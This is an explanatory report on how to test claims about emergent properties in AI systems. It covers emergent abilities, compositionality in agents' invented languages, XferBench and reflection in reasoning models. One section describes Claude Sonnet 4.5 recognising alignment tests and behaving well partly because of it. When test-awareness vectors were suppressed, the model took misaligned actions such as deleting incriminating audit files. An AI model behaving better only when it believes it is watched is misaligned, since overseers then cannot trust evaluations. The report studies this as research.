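A rise in per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.95 lifts the exact-match score from about 0.03 to 0.60, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Small test sets exaggerate the jump. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it will most likely score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability. These figures treat mistakes on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but find that the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

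"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of score, using the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size. When the same outputs were scored by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens to change, add or delete to get the right answer, the improvement was smooth. With a larger test set, even the small models scored above chance on accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified by hand appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit.

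The researchers also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The same could happen with an unrewarded behaviour. If a team counts agents as having a shared code only when all ten symbols in a message are right, the code will seem to appear suddenly.

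Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to come from the analysis, not that language models can't have such abilities. Later work has mostly supported this claim and rejected the idea that all jumps are artefacts. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed three models of different sizes through training and found that jumps on two knowledge tests remained under continuous scores.

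It also argues that a smooth score can mislead. The *Brier score*, which Schaeffer and colleagues used on multiple-choice tasks, adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each equally likely to be right, a model that always puts its full weight on option A averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The error halves even though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Token edit distance has a similar weakness. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 is only one token off but wrong by 7,000.

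Berti and colleagues also describe work that partly reconciles the two sides. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which an ability appears, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The jump is real for a single run, but the chance of success rises smoothly with size. Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks, found no sharp transitions. Gu and colleagues (2025) did find them in models learning facts from a mixture of sources, even with a continuous measure of error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the case for continuous measures but also reports discontinuous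 behaviour. So a jump under one pass-or-fail score is weak evidence of a new ability, and a team should also report a score with partial credit.

### A model that recognised the test

The drop to 0% on Anthropic's alignment tests, which Google DeepMind cites as an example of useful interpretability work, shows the same problem in a deployed model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the main test, which used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave for its own benefit. In one, it could delete audit files that linked its recommendations of suppliers to payments it had received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a misaligned action in none of the 100 scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

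The researchers chose 14 vectors that they suspected represented awareness of being tested. Ten came from sparse autoencoders and four from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "a fictional scenario" and "a real scenario". Suppressing any one of them while the model ran made it mention a test less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, while suppressing others left it at 0%. Most of those increases were to between 1% and 5%, and the largest was to 8 to 9%.

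The 8% is therefore the result for the most effective vectors, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect without garbling the output. It is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it believed the situation was real. That rate could be lower, because the vectors were picked and tuned for effect, or higher, because the steering only partly removed the awareness. Because the sample is small, eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, which includes the 11% of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.

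Steering can also damage a model, and a damaged model might misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. To check for this, Anthropic suppressed ten random vectors of the same strength as those from the autoencoders. The model still mentioned tests less often, though the reduction was smaller, and it took no misaligned actions. This is good evidence against general damage, but it doesn't settle Google DeepMind's worry that the vectors themselves contain something related to misbehaviour. Anthropic considers this less likely, because the prompts behind the vectors mention nothing good or bad, but can't rule it out.

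Other test sets gave weaker results. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model mentioned a test every time, and suppression raised misaligned actions from 0 to a few percent. On scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and misaligned actions stayed at 0% under suppression. The financial scenarios are some evidence against the idea that the vectors cause misbehaviour by themselves, because a vector that made the model unethical should have had some effect there.

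Anthropic also steered an earlier version of the model, from the same training process, to suppress its awareness of being tested. That version's misaligned actions rose more than the final model's did, in some cases above the rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the final model's good conduct depends partly on its awareness of being tested, and that the model had also improved in other ways. This is more cautious than Google DeepMind's summary that the tests measured awareness of testing and not alignment. Anthropic also thinks the results could occur without deliberate deception, since noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, similarly could not rule out that the low rates of deception came at least partly from the model's awareness, according to Fortune (2025).

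The problem soon appeared in other models. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results for scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it recognised the tests, and the company no longer trusted them to represent real behaviour. Anthropic made awareness of testing part of its alignment assessment for the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic reports improvements over Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures. As with the drop to 0%, any such improvement could come from the model recognising the tests, so the scores need to be reported with how often it did so and what happened when researchers suppressed that recognition.

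### Running the checks

The most direct check is to scramble or block the property and see whether the measure changes. Speaker consistency did not collapse when the agents received random symbols, as a measure of communication should have. Replacing messages with other valid messages is better than deleting them, because neural networks can fail on any unfamiliar input. An agent that has never seen an empty message may do badly when it receives one, even if the original messages contained nothing useful. The equivalent test for the lie detector in the claim sheet would be to pair each answer with the chain of thought from a different answer. If the detector still flagged as many false answers, it would be picking up something else, such as the topic of the question.

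A system known to lack the property shows how high the measure can go without it. Lowe and colleagues tested agents whose message output was never trained, and these scored 0.686 in the largest games, more than the trained agents. To test a measure of self-checking that counts phrases like "wait, let me check", a team could insert the phrase at random points in transcripts where the model checks nothing. For the lie detector, the best comparison is an agent that reports a test result wrongly because it misread the log. If the detector flags these honest mistakes as often as lies, it is detecting errors rather than lies. Testing a system known to have the property is just as useful, and would have revealed that instantaneous coordination gives a score of 0 to a receiver that always uses the message.

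The team should also read samples of the raw behaviour. Anyone who read the Sonnet 4.5 transcripts would have learned that the model kept mentioning tests, which the 0% didn't show. Reading works best if the team draws the samples at random, includes some that the measure rates low, and judges them before looking at their scores. But it doesn't replace the other checks, because what a model writes can mislead, as the message logs in the matrix games show, and so can what it leaves out. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test, but it deleted them when researchers suppressed one of the test-related vectors. Anthropic suggests that the model may have suspected a test without saying so, though it adds that the steering may simply have weakened the model's reasoning.

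## Check that the property rises and falls with success on the problem

Once a team can detect a property reliably, it can check whether systems with more of it do better on the underlying problem. Researchers studying emergent languages, for example, measured compositionality for years before testing systematically whether it brought the benefit they expected.

A language is compositional if its speakers name a combination by combining the names of its parts. Someone who has heard "blue circle", "blue square" and "red circle" can say "red square" without having heard it. Researchers therefore expected agents with compositional languages to generalise, that is, to communicate correctly about objects they had not seen in training. According to *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, the field saw compositionality as a precondition for generalising at scale, although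 a few early results cast doubt on this.

### Measuring compositionality

Most studies use *topographic similarity*, which is high if similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, a researcher counts the attributes in which the objects differ, d(xᵢ, xⱼ), and the edit distance between their messages, e(mᵢ, mⱼ). Then

topsim = ρ[ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), e(mᵢ, mⱼ) ] over all pairs of objects,

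where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It compares the order of the two sets of distances and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

Suppose two languages name the same four objects. Language A calls the blue circle KA, the blue square KE, the red circle MA and the red square ME. Language B is the same except that it swaps the two red messages, so the red circle is ME and the red square is MA.

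| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Edit distance in A | Edit distance in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, red square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue square, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In each column, the four 1s share the rank 2.5 and the two 2s share the rank 5.5. The average rank is 3.5, so each 1 has a deviation of −1 and each 2 has a deviation of +2. The squared deviations in a column add up to 4 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 12. For language A, the products of the deviations also add up to 12, so topsim is 12/12 = 1. For language B, they add up to 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −6, so topsim is −6/12 = −0.5.

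A receiver that knows the words for three objects in language A can work out the fourth, because M means red and E means square. The same reasoning fails in language B, because the second letter means one thing after K and the opposite after M.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added a stricter measure, *positional disentanglement*, which checks whether each position in a message is about one attribute only:

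posdis = (1/L) · Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ)

Here L is the message length, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and I is mutual information, the quantity behind speaker consistency. Attribute a₁ is the one that position j carries the most information about, and a₂ is the runner-up. H(sⱼ) is the entropy of the symbol, which measures how much it varies. Language A has a posdis of 1. In language B, the first letter gives only the colour, so it scores 1. The second letter on its own gives neither colour nor shape, so it scores 0, and posdis is 0.5.

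Their third measure, *bag-of-symbols disentanglement*, does the same for languages in which order doesn't matter. Across all the languages that emerged in their experiments, topographic similarity had a correlation of only 0.08 with positional disentanglement and 0.38 with bag-of-symbols disentanglement. Although all three are supposed to measure compositionality, a language can easily be compositional by one and not by another.

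### Many languages and almost no correlation

Chaabouni and colleagues used a version of the sender-receiver game in which the receiver must name every attribute of the object. Objects had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, for a total of 25 to 10,000 possible objects. They also varied the vocabulary and the message length, and ran each setting ten times from different random starting points. They held back a random 10% of the objects for testing and analysed only the runs in which the agents had mastered the training objects.

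Generalisation depended most on the number of possible objects, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Agents failed on all new combinations when objects had two attributes of 10 values each, but often got nearly all of them right when each attribute had 100 values. The variety of objects that agents saw also mattered, not only the number. When the researchers drew 10,000 objects from spaces of 10,000, 19,600 and 40,000, accuracy on new combinations was 92.7%, 66.7% and 22.8% respectively. In the larger spaces, agents saw each value alongside a smaller share of the others.

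Compositionality made no such difference. At least one of the three measures correlated with accuracy on new combinations at the 1% significance level in only 4 of 141 settings, about as many as chance alone would produce if the measures were independent. Among runs with more than 98% accuracy in one typical setting, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

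With only ten runs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to pass that threshold, so a moderate link could go unnoticed in any one setting, but it would be hard to miss across 141. If the true correlation were 0.5 everywhere, about one setting in eight, or some 17 of the 141, would pass for each measure. The result is weaker for settings where nearly every run failed or nearly every run succeeded, since an accuracy that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything.

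One of the languages shows how agents can generalise without a fully compositional code. Its messages had three symbols, though two would have been enough for the two attributes. The third symbol mostly encoded the first attribute, and the second symbol mostly encoded the second. Both were sometimes ambiguous, and the first symbol, which was related to both attributes, resolved the ambiguity. Another language spread information about both attributes almost evenly over all three positions, and its agents still got more than 99% of new combinations right.

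Of the languages that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, one measure of compositionality, 90% reached at least 80% accuracy on new combinations. With the same cutoff, the figure was 50% for the bag-of-symbols score and 11% for topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that positional disentanglement is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. These percentages pool all settings, so differences in the number of objects could explain part of the pattern.

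The other advantage appeared when they froze a sender that had learned to generalise and trained a new receiver to understand it. With 100 values per attribute, 100 symbols and messages of length three, positional disentanglement had a correlation of 0.87 with how fast the new receiver learned if its network was identical to the original, 0.71 if it was much smaller and 0.35 if it was a different type. With 50 symbols and messages of length twelve, most of these correlations disappeared. The same property, in the same languages, correlated with success at teaching newcomers but not at naming new combinations. A team that had written only "compositional languages are better" on its claim sheet could have cited either result.

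### Languages written by hand

A correlation study can use only the languages that happen to emerge, and in the typical setting above none came close to the maximum score of 1. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) avoided this limit by using hand-designed languages. Objects had two attributes with 31 values each. In the compositional language, each symbol gave one attribute, in order. In the entangled language, the first symbol was the first attribute minus the second, and the second symbol was their sum, both modulo 31. An object with the values 4 and 7 becomes the message 28, 11. Each message still identifies exactly one object, but recovering either attribute requires both symbols.

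They then trained receivers on three tasks, 20 times each, and held back a fifth of the objects. The table gives the results for one of their two network types. The other followed the same pattern.

| What the receiver has to output | Accuracy on new objects, compositional | Accuracy on new objects, entangled | Training rounds needed, compositional | Training rounds needed, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
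| The two attributes | 0.97 | 0.08 | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| Their difference and sum | 0.06 | 0.97 | 20.1 | 5.5 |
| Two other arithmetic mixtures of them | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

Which language works better depends on how well its symbols match what the receiver has to produce. In a second experiment, the messages gave the position of a point on a plane, either by its ordinary coordinates or by coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, so that each number mixed the two original coordinates. Receivers learned both about equally well, because a typical network's output layer can undo a rotation as easily as it can copy a number. Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers should perhaps drop compositionality as an end goal and aim directly for the properties they want, such as fast learning and generalisation.

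The first row of the table seems to contradict Chaabouni and colleagues, whose receivers often generalised from entangled languages on the same task. The results probably differ because their sender and receiver trained together and could settle on a code that suited the receiver's network. A receiver that has to learn a language it didn't help create can't do this, and Chaabouni and colleagues also found an advantage for compositional languages in that situation. The hand-written experiment also had only 961 objects, and generalisation is harder when the space of objects is small.

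The task with the difference and the sum is artificial. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept the result but argue that in the real world the same factors recur in many situations and matter separately for different tasks. For example, many languages have a word for water, but none needs one for "water and the wind is blowing". This argument about typical tasks is a good reason to expect compositional languages to help in practice, but it doesn't replace a test on a particular task.

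### Which cases to hold back

Auersperger and Pecina mainly object to the test data. If a researcher holds back a random 10% of the objects, the agents have already seen every attribute value in dozens of combinations. A network can handle the held-out objects in many ways, so success on them doesn't show whether it works by combining parts.

They kept the setting with two attributes of 100 values, but in training the value 0 appeared in only three objects: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The agents also trained on 90% of the objects without a 0. The other 10% formed the ordinary test set, and the remaining 196 objects with a 0 formed a harder one. An agent that has seen 0 only next to 0 and 1 must treat it as a separate part to name an object like (0, 57).

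The researchers compared the original networks with a design that uses a modified attention mechanism and had done well on similar problems. They ran each 20 times.

| | Original networks | Modified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ordinary test set | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on objects with the rare value | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.71 |
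| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.67 | 0.11 |

No run with a low score on topographic similarity or positional disentanglement did well on the rare value, and many runs with high scores also failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient, the reverse of the earlier conclusion.

Their design supports the point about test data, because the original networks scored 91% on the ordinary test and 0% on the harder one. A random test set can therefore hide a complete failure. The design gives much less support to the claim that compositionality is necessary. The two groups differ in their networks as well as their languages, and either difference could explain why one group succeeded. Another of their experiments suggests that the networks matter on their own, because scores differed even though every receiver got perfectly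 regular hand-written messages. The original type got only 44% of the objects with the rare value right, against 100% for the modified type, and shrinking the original network's hidden layer raised its score to 81%.

The harder test is also less informative than its 196 objects suggest. The agents usually named the other value correctly, so the outcome depended on whether they could name 0 in each position. Accuracies clustered near 0, 0.5 and 1, and each run gave two pass-or-fail results. Auersperger and Pecina also concede that one or two examples may be too few for a network to learn a symbol, though they point out that people can do it. A better test would make several values rare and compare more and less compositional languages from the same type of network. Until somebody runs one, the finding of Chaabouni and colleagues still holds for ordinary new combinations, and whether compositionality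 is needed for rare parts remains open.

### Scores that rise while performance falls

The same question came up in work on images. A *disentangled representation* is an internal description in which each number captures one feature of the input, such as an object's colour or position. Researchers have wanted such representations for much the same reason they have wanted compositional languages. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, 2022) compared disentangled representations with emergent languages on two sets of images, one of simple shapes and one of real objects held by a robot arm.

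They trained each model on a tenth of the images, without labels, to compress and rebuild them. They then froze the model and trained a linear predictor on a few hundred labelled images to identify features such as shape, size and position. The test images showed new combinations of familiar features. Two of the models use a penalty, with strength β, to encourage disentanglement. In the third, a speaker encodes the image as a message and a listener rebuilds the image from it.

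Raising β tended to raise the standard disentanglement scores, as intended, but it lowered accuracy on new combinations. In most cases the best setting was β = 0, which means no penalty. Disentanglement itself may not be harmful, because a higher β also limits how much information gets through, and the lost information could explain the drop. Still, a team choosing models by their disentanglement score would usually have picked models that did worse on new combinations.

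The emergent-language models generalised better than the other two, especially with few labels. But their topographic similarity correlated below 0.5 with accuracy on new combinations. The linear predictor did poorly when given the messages themselves, and the good results came from the layer where the listener had already processed the message. Xu and colleagues ran each model three times and used images with few features, all equally common, so the ranking may not hold for richer images. Their advice resembles Kharitonov and Baroni's, that researchers who want generalisation should measure it directly.

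*Math Takes Two* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents have to develop a code of eight symbols for arrays of objects, and it scores their success on new combinations directly. But *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes topographic similarity as a widely used way to assess how well agents generalise. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) found that emergent languages mostly scored lower than natural ones, and that the one exception, at 0.507, was within the natural range. Human languages evidently generalise without scoring near the maximum, so a score of 1 is an odd target. In *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Peters writes that the field's major limitations include a lack of common metrics and a shortage of research on how the measured characteristics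 relate to each other and to the experimental settings.

### XferBench

One response to this dispute is to test how useful a language is instead of scoring single properties. In *XferBench*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) score an emergent language by how well it prepares a model for human language. They train a small language model, with 65 million parameters, on 15 million tokens of the emergent language. They then reset the layers that store the vocabulary, so that only more general structure can carry over, and continue training on 2 million tokens of a human language. Finally, they measure *cross-entropy*, which is how poorly the model predicts each token on average, on unseen text in that language. The final score is the average over ten human languages, including Basque, Danish and Urdu, and lower is better.

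Scores ranged from about 5.2 to 5.5. At 5.2, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly 180 equally likely tokens, and at 5.5, among about 240. Pretraining on human languages gave the best scores. Most emergent languages did about as well as artificial strings of nested brackets, and pretraining on random tokens gave worse scores than no pretraining.

To check the score against a more practical task, Boldt and Mortensen pretrained models on the same sources and then trained them to translate English into French. Cross-entropy and translation scores had a correlation of −0.75 to −0.84, depending on the set-up (negative because lower cross-entropy is better). But the 17 sources included seven human languages and two random or untrained baselines, so a measure could produce a strong correlation by separating these very different groups, even if it ranked the six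 emergent languages badly. In one set-up, pretraining on five of the six emergent languages led to worse translations than no pretraining.

The benchmark also conflicts with the older goal. If objects are equally common and a language has one word for each attribute value, its words are equally common too. Its word frequencies look like those of random tokens, which were the worst training material. Boldt and Mortensen therefore warn that a fully compositional language could score very poorly.

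The same researchers, Boldt and Mortensen, optimised the score in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025). They searched over settings such as vocabulary size, message length and learning rate, running 1,171 trials in four rounds that each built on the results of the one before. To save time, they scored the trials on Danish only, which had predicted the full score almost perfectly for earlier languages. They then tested the three best emergent languages on all ten human languages.

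These three beat every earlier emergent language and also Hindi, the worst-scoring human language. Beating Hindi is less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmark's tokeniser uses more than twice as many tokens for Hindi as for French, so a model pretrained on Hindi sees much less text. The optimised languages still scored well below the other human languages in the comparison.

The researchers also tried a faster stand-in for the score, entropy, which is higher when a language uses more words and uses them more evenly. Entropy takes seconds to compute, while the score takes close to an hour. Among randomly chosen settings, entropy and the benchmark score had a correlation of −0.57. But the languages found by maximising entropy were significantly worse than those from the main search. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law. Low-entropy languages nearly always scored badly, but high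 entropy didn't guarantee a good score, and searching for it can find languages whose entropy is high for unhelpful reasons.

Whether XferBench has become a new proxy depends on the underlying problem. If the goal is training data for language models, the score is a small-scale version of the goal, and optimising it is reasonable as long as the gains carry over to larger models. If the goal is languages that resemble human ones, as the title of the 2025 work suggests, the search optimised a proxy. The winning languages still differed from human ones in their word frequencies. Human languages have a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones, whereas in the winning languages many words had similar frequencies and the rest hardly occurred. Boldt and Mortensen attribute this partly to the objects in the game, which were all equally likely. In 2024 they had left finding out what XferBench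 measures to future work. It would be useful to run the optimised languages through the translation test, which the search didn't optimise.

### Designing the test

The disagreements over compositionality suggest how to set up a correlation test for any emergent property.

Both the property and success have to vary widely for a correlation to show. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) found that the regularity of emergent languages correlated strongly with generalisation early in training. The correlation disappeared once the languages were regular enough to generalise reliably, so a team that tests only finished systems could miss a real link. The team should include partly trained systems and build the extremes by hand if they don't arise naturally. It also needs enough runs, since a rank correlation of about 0.36 is significant at the 1% level with 50 runs but not with 10.

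The task has to stay the same when testing whether the property rises and falls with success. Chaabouni and colleagues found that topographic similarity fell as they gave agents more possible messages, so they computed their correlations within each setting. Pooling the settings would have mixed the effect of the language with the effect of having more messages. The same problem arises with self-checking in reasoning models. Suppose a model checks its work twice on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and checks eight times on hard questions and gets 40% right. Across all questions, more checking is correlated with lower accuracy, even if every check helps. A better test has the model answer each question 50 times and looks at whether, within each question, the answers with more checking are correct more often.

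The held-out cases must be ones that a system can't solve without the property. A team can check this by running a system known to lack it. If that system passes, as the original networks nearly did on the random test set, the cases are too easy. For self-checking, suitable cases are questions that the model usually gets wrong on its first attempt but could correct on a second look.

Even a well-designed correlation is only a first test. If there is no link across a wide range and on suitable cases, the team should drop the claim or restate it for another problem, as Chaabouni and colleagues did when they turned from new combinations to new learners. If there is a link, something else may still cause both the property and the success. Among 50 answers to one question, those with many checks may be the ones that started badly, or the ones in which the model wrote more. To find out whether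 the checks themselves help, the team has to add or remove them.

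## Change the property directly and see whether performance follows

The best-studied case of adding and removing an emergent property concerns reasoning models. Their chains of thought often include remarks like "that's too high, let me try something else", although developers reward only the final answer. Abandoning a failing approach is called *backtracking*, and going back over a step or an answer is called *reflection*. Many people have taken both as signs that a model reasons well. Two experiments from 2025 tested this by adding and removing such behaviour, and their results seem at first to conflict.

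### Teaching a model to backtrack

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why the same training improved one small model much more than another. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format, with nothing for checking or backtracking. Both models performed poorly at first, but after 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

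The researchers then had another language model count four behaviours in the transcripts: verification (checking a result), backtracking, subgoal setting (choosing an intermediate step to aim for) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama even before the training. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and verification and backtracking became common. Llama showed little of either throughout. But two models from different companies differ in many ways, so this is only a correlation.

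The intervention was to *prime* the models, which meant training them briefly on example solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, with instructions on which behaviours to use and which to avoid. There were five sets of 1,000 training examples: backtracking alone, backtracking paired with each of the other three behaviours in turn, and all four together. Both models then improved substantially during reinforcement learning, and Llama caught up with Qwen.

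A small amount of priming can matter this much because reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does at least occasionally. With 1,000 attempts per training step, a model that backtracks in one attempt out of 5,000 does so about once every five steps, and the backtracking is reinforced only if the answer is also right. A model that backtracks in one attempt out of 20 does so in about 50 attempts per step.

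Training also weakened some of the primed behaviours. Llama models primed with all four kept backtracking and verification but gradually lost the other two. Late in its own training, Qwen stopped writing explicit checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but still searched by trying one combination after another until it found the right one.

### What the controls rule out

Priming also made Llama's responses longer, which gave the model more room to compute. To test whether length alone explained the gain, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with an empty chain of thought, and separately with placeholder tokens that matched the length of the examples showing all four behaviours. In both cases its performance ended at about 30–35%, roughly the same as without priming.

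Llama might also have learned from the correct solutions in the examples, so the researchers made a set in which every solution showed the four behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after priming on this set. This makes sense if the model gets the habit of searching from priming and learns which searches succeed from the later reward.

All these examples came from Countdown itself, so the researchers also looked for the behaviours in ordinary mathematical web pages. They built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from pages with the behaviours and one from pages with almost none, and had a language model rewrite each page as a question, some thinking and an answer. Llama matched Qwen on Countdown after further training on the first set, but improved little after training on the second. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the rewriting model had explicit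 instructions to include the behaviours in the first set, and pages that show somebody changing their mind may also contain better worked solutions.

The filler control has a similar weakness. A string of placeholders has the right length but contains no numbers, arithmetic or attempts, so it rules out length as the explanation but little else. A closer control would be a solution of the same length that works through a single attempt in great detail and never abandons it. The design also can't isolate the effect of verification, since every set contained backtracking.

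Gandhi and colleagues conclude that a model needs the behaviours to make use of longer reasoning. Their controls show the weaker result that filler isn't enough. They came closest to testing removal when they primed Qwen with the empty chain of thought, after which it stopped exploring the behaviours and did worse. But that priming discouraged all written reasoning, not only backtracking.

They don't mention repeat runs either. Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, trained vision language models three times per setting and found that response length depended noticeably on the random starting point. Chance is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap that several primed versions closed, but it could easily explain smaller differences between the priming sets.

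### Reflections that confirm the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models that already reflect a great deal, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 transcripts from each model on five sets of mathematical problems. They used a language model to mark every line of a transcript that states an answer to the question, and counted everything after the first such line as reflection. People checked 426 of the marked answers and approved 94% of them.

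More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens, although the averages in the study's detailed breakdown come to about 15% to 41%. Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points from the first answer to the final one.

The figure of 90% sounds more damning than it is, because a check on a right answer can't correct anything. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, c the chance that reflection repairs a wrong answer and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

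gain from reflection = (1 − p) · c − p · d.

One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got 81.2% of its first answers and 84.7% of its final answers right. A perfect checker could have added only 18.8 points, and would mostly have confirmed answers that were already right. The 3.5-point gain means that reflection corrected at least 19% of the wrong first answers, and more if it also changed some right answers to wrong ones. Reflection used 29% of the model's tokens, and whether the gain justifies that depends on how serious a wrong answer is.

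The averages also hide large differences between test sets. On the olympiad problems, reflection added 3.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the model. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school competition, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1.

These figures come from comparing answers within a transcript, but Kang and colleagues also stopped the reflections directly. They trained a small model to detect when Qwen3-8B wrote an answer, and ended the reasoning there. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 estimated from the transcripts, and token use fell by 29.9%. They then used a second small model to predict from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help, and let Qwen3-8B continue to its third answer when the prediction was yes. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%.

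### Training on truncated transcripts

Models trained on long, reflective transcripts do better than others, which is puzzling if reflections do so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this with transcripts written by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They chose transcripts that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They made six versions of each, cut after the first through the sixth statement of an answer, then inserted the marker that ends the thinking and let the original model write its final reply. They discarded the fewer than 0.5% of cases in which the reply differed from the answer at the cut.

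This gave six training sets that differed in how much reflection they contained. Longer transcripts also contain more text to learn from, so the researchers trimmed every set to 28 million tokens. As a result, the set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 questions, and the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405. They trained two ordinary chat models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set.

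With the transcripts from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the most reflective set scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least reflective one, even though they had seen half as many questions. To see where the gain came from, write A(t, u) for a model's accuracy, where t is 1 if its training included reflection and u is 1 if it reflects when answering. The accuracy of the first answer stands in for u = 0. Then

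A(1,1) − A(0,1) = [A(1,0) − A(0,0)] + {[A(1,1) − A(1,0)] − [A(0,1) − A(0,0)]}.

In the experiment, 3.75 points of the 4.05-point gain came from better first answers. Only 0.30 came from an improvement in what reflection added afterwards, even though the models trained on the most reflective set wrote on average 5,636 more tokens of reflection per question. With the DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, better first answers contributed 2.65 points and the improvement in what reflection added contributed 1.15.

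Kang and colleagues suggest that models learn more from reflective transcripts because these contain several approaches to the same problem. The experiment didn't test this. Training on transcripts of the same length that only reword their first solution would show whether the variety matters or repetition is enough.

One experiment tested whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct itself. Each of about 6,000 problems had two transcripts, one in which a wrong answer became right and one that only confirmed a right answer. The experiment varied the share of corrective transcripts from 0% to 100%. Raising the share did not improve accuracy, and the chance of repairing a wrong answer stayed between about 4% and 6% for each new attempt.

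The same pattern appeared in two models compared before and after reinforcement learning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 4.6 points and the contribution of reflection grew by 0.3 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.7 and 0.1 points.

### Why the two results can both be right

Gandhi and colleagues showed that models starting with these behaviours learn more from reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues showed that, once a model is trained, the text after its first answer adds only a few points. Both results can be true if reflection helps mainly during learning.

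The two groups also measured different behaviour. When a model in Countdown tries a combination, misses the target and tries another, it is still searching for an answer. Kang and colleagues counted only what happens after the model has stated an answer, so any dead end before that is part of the first attempt. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether backtracking before an answer is useful.

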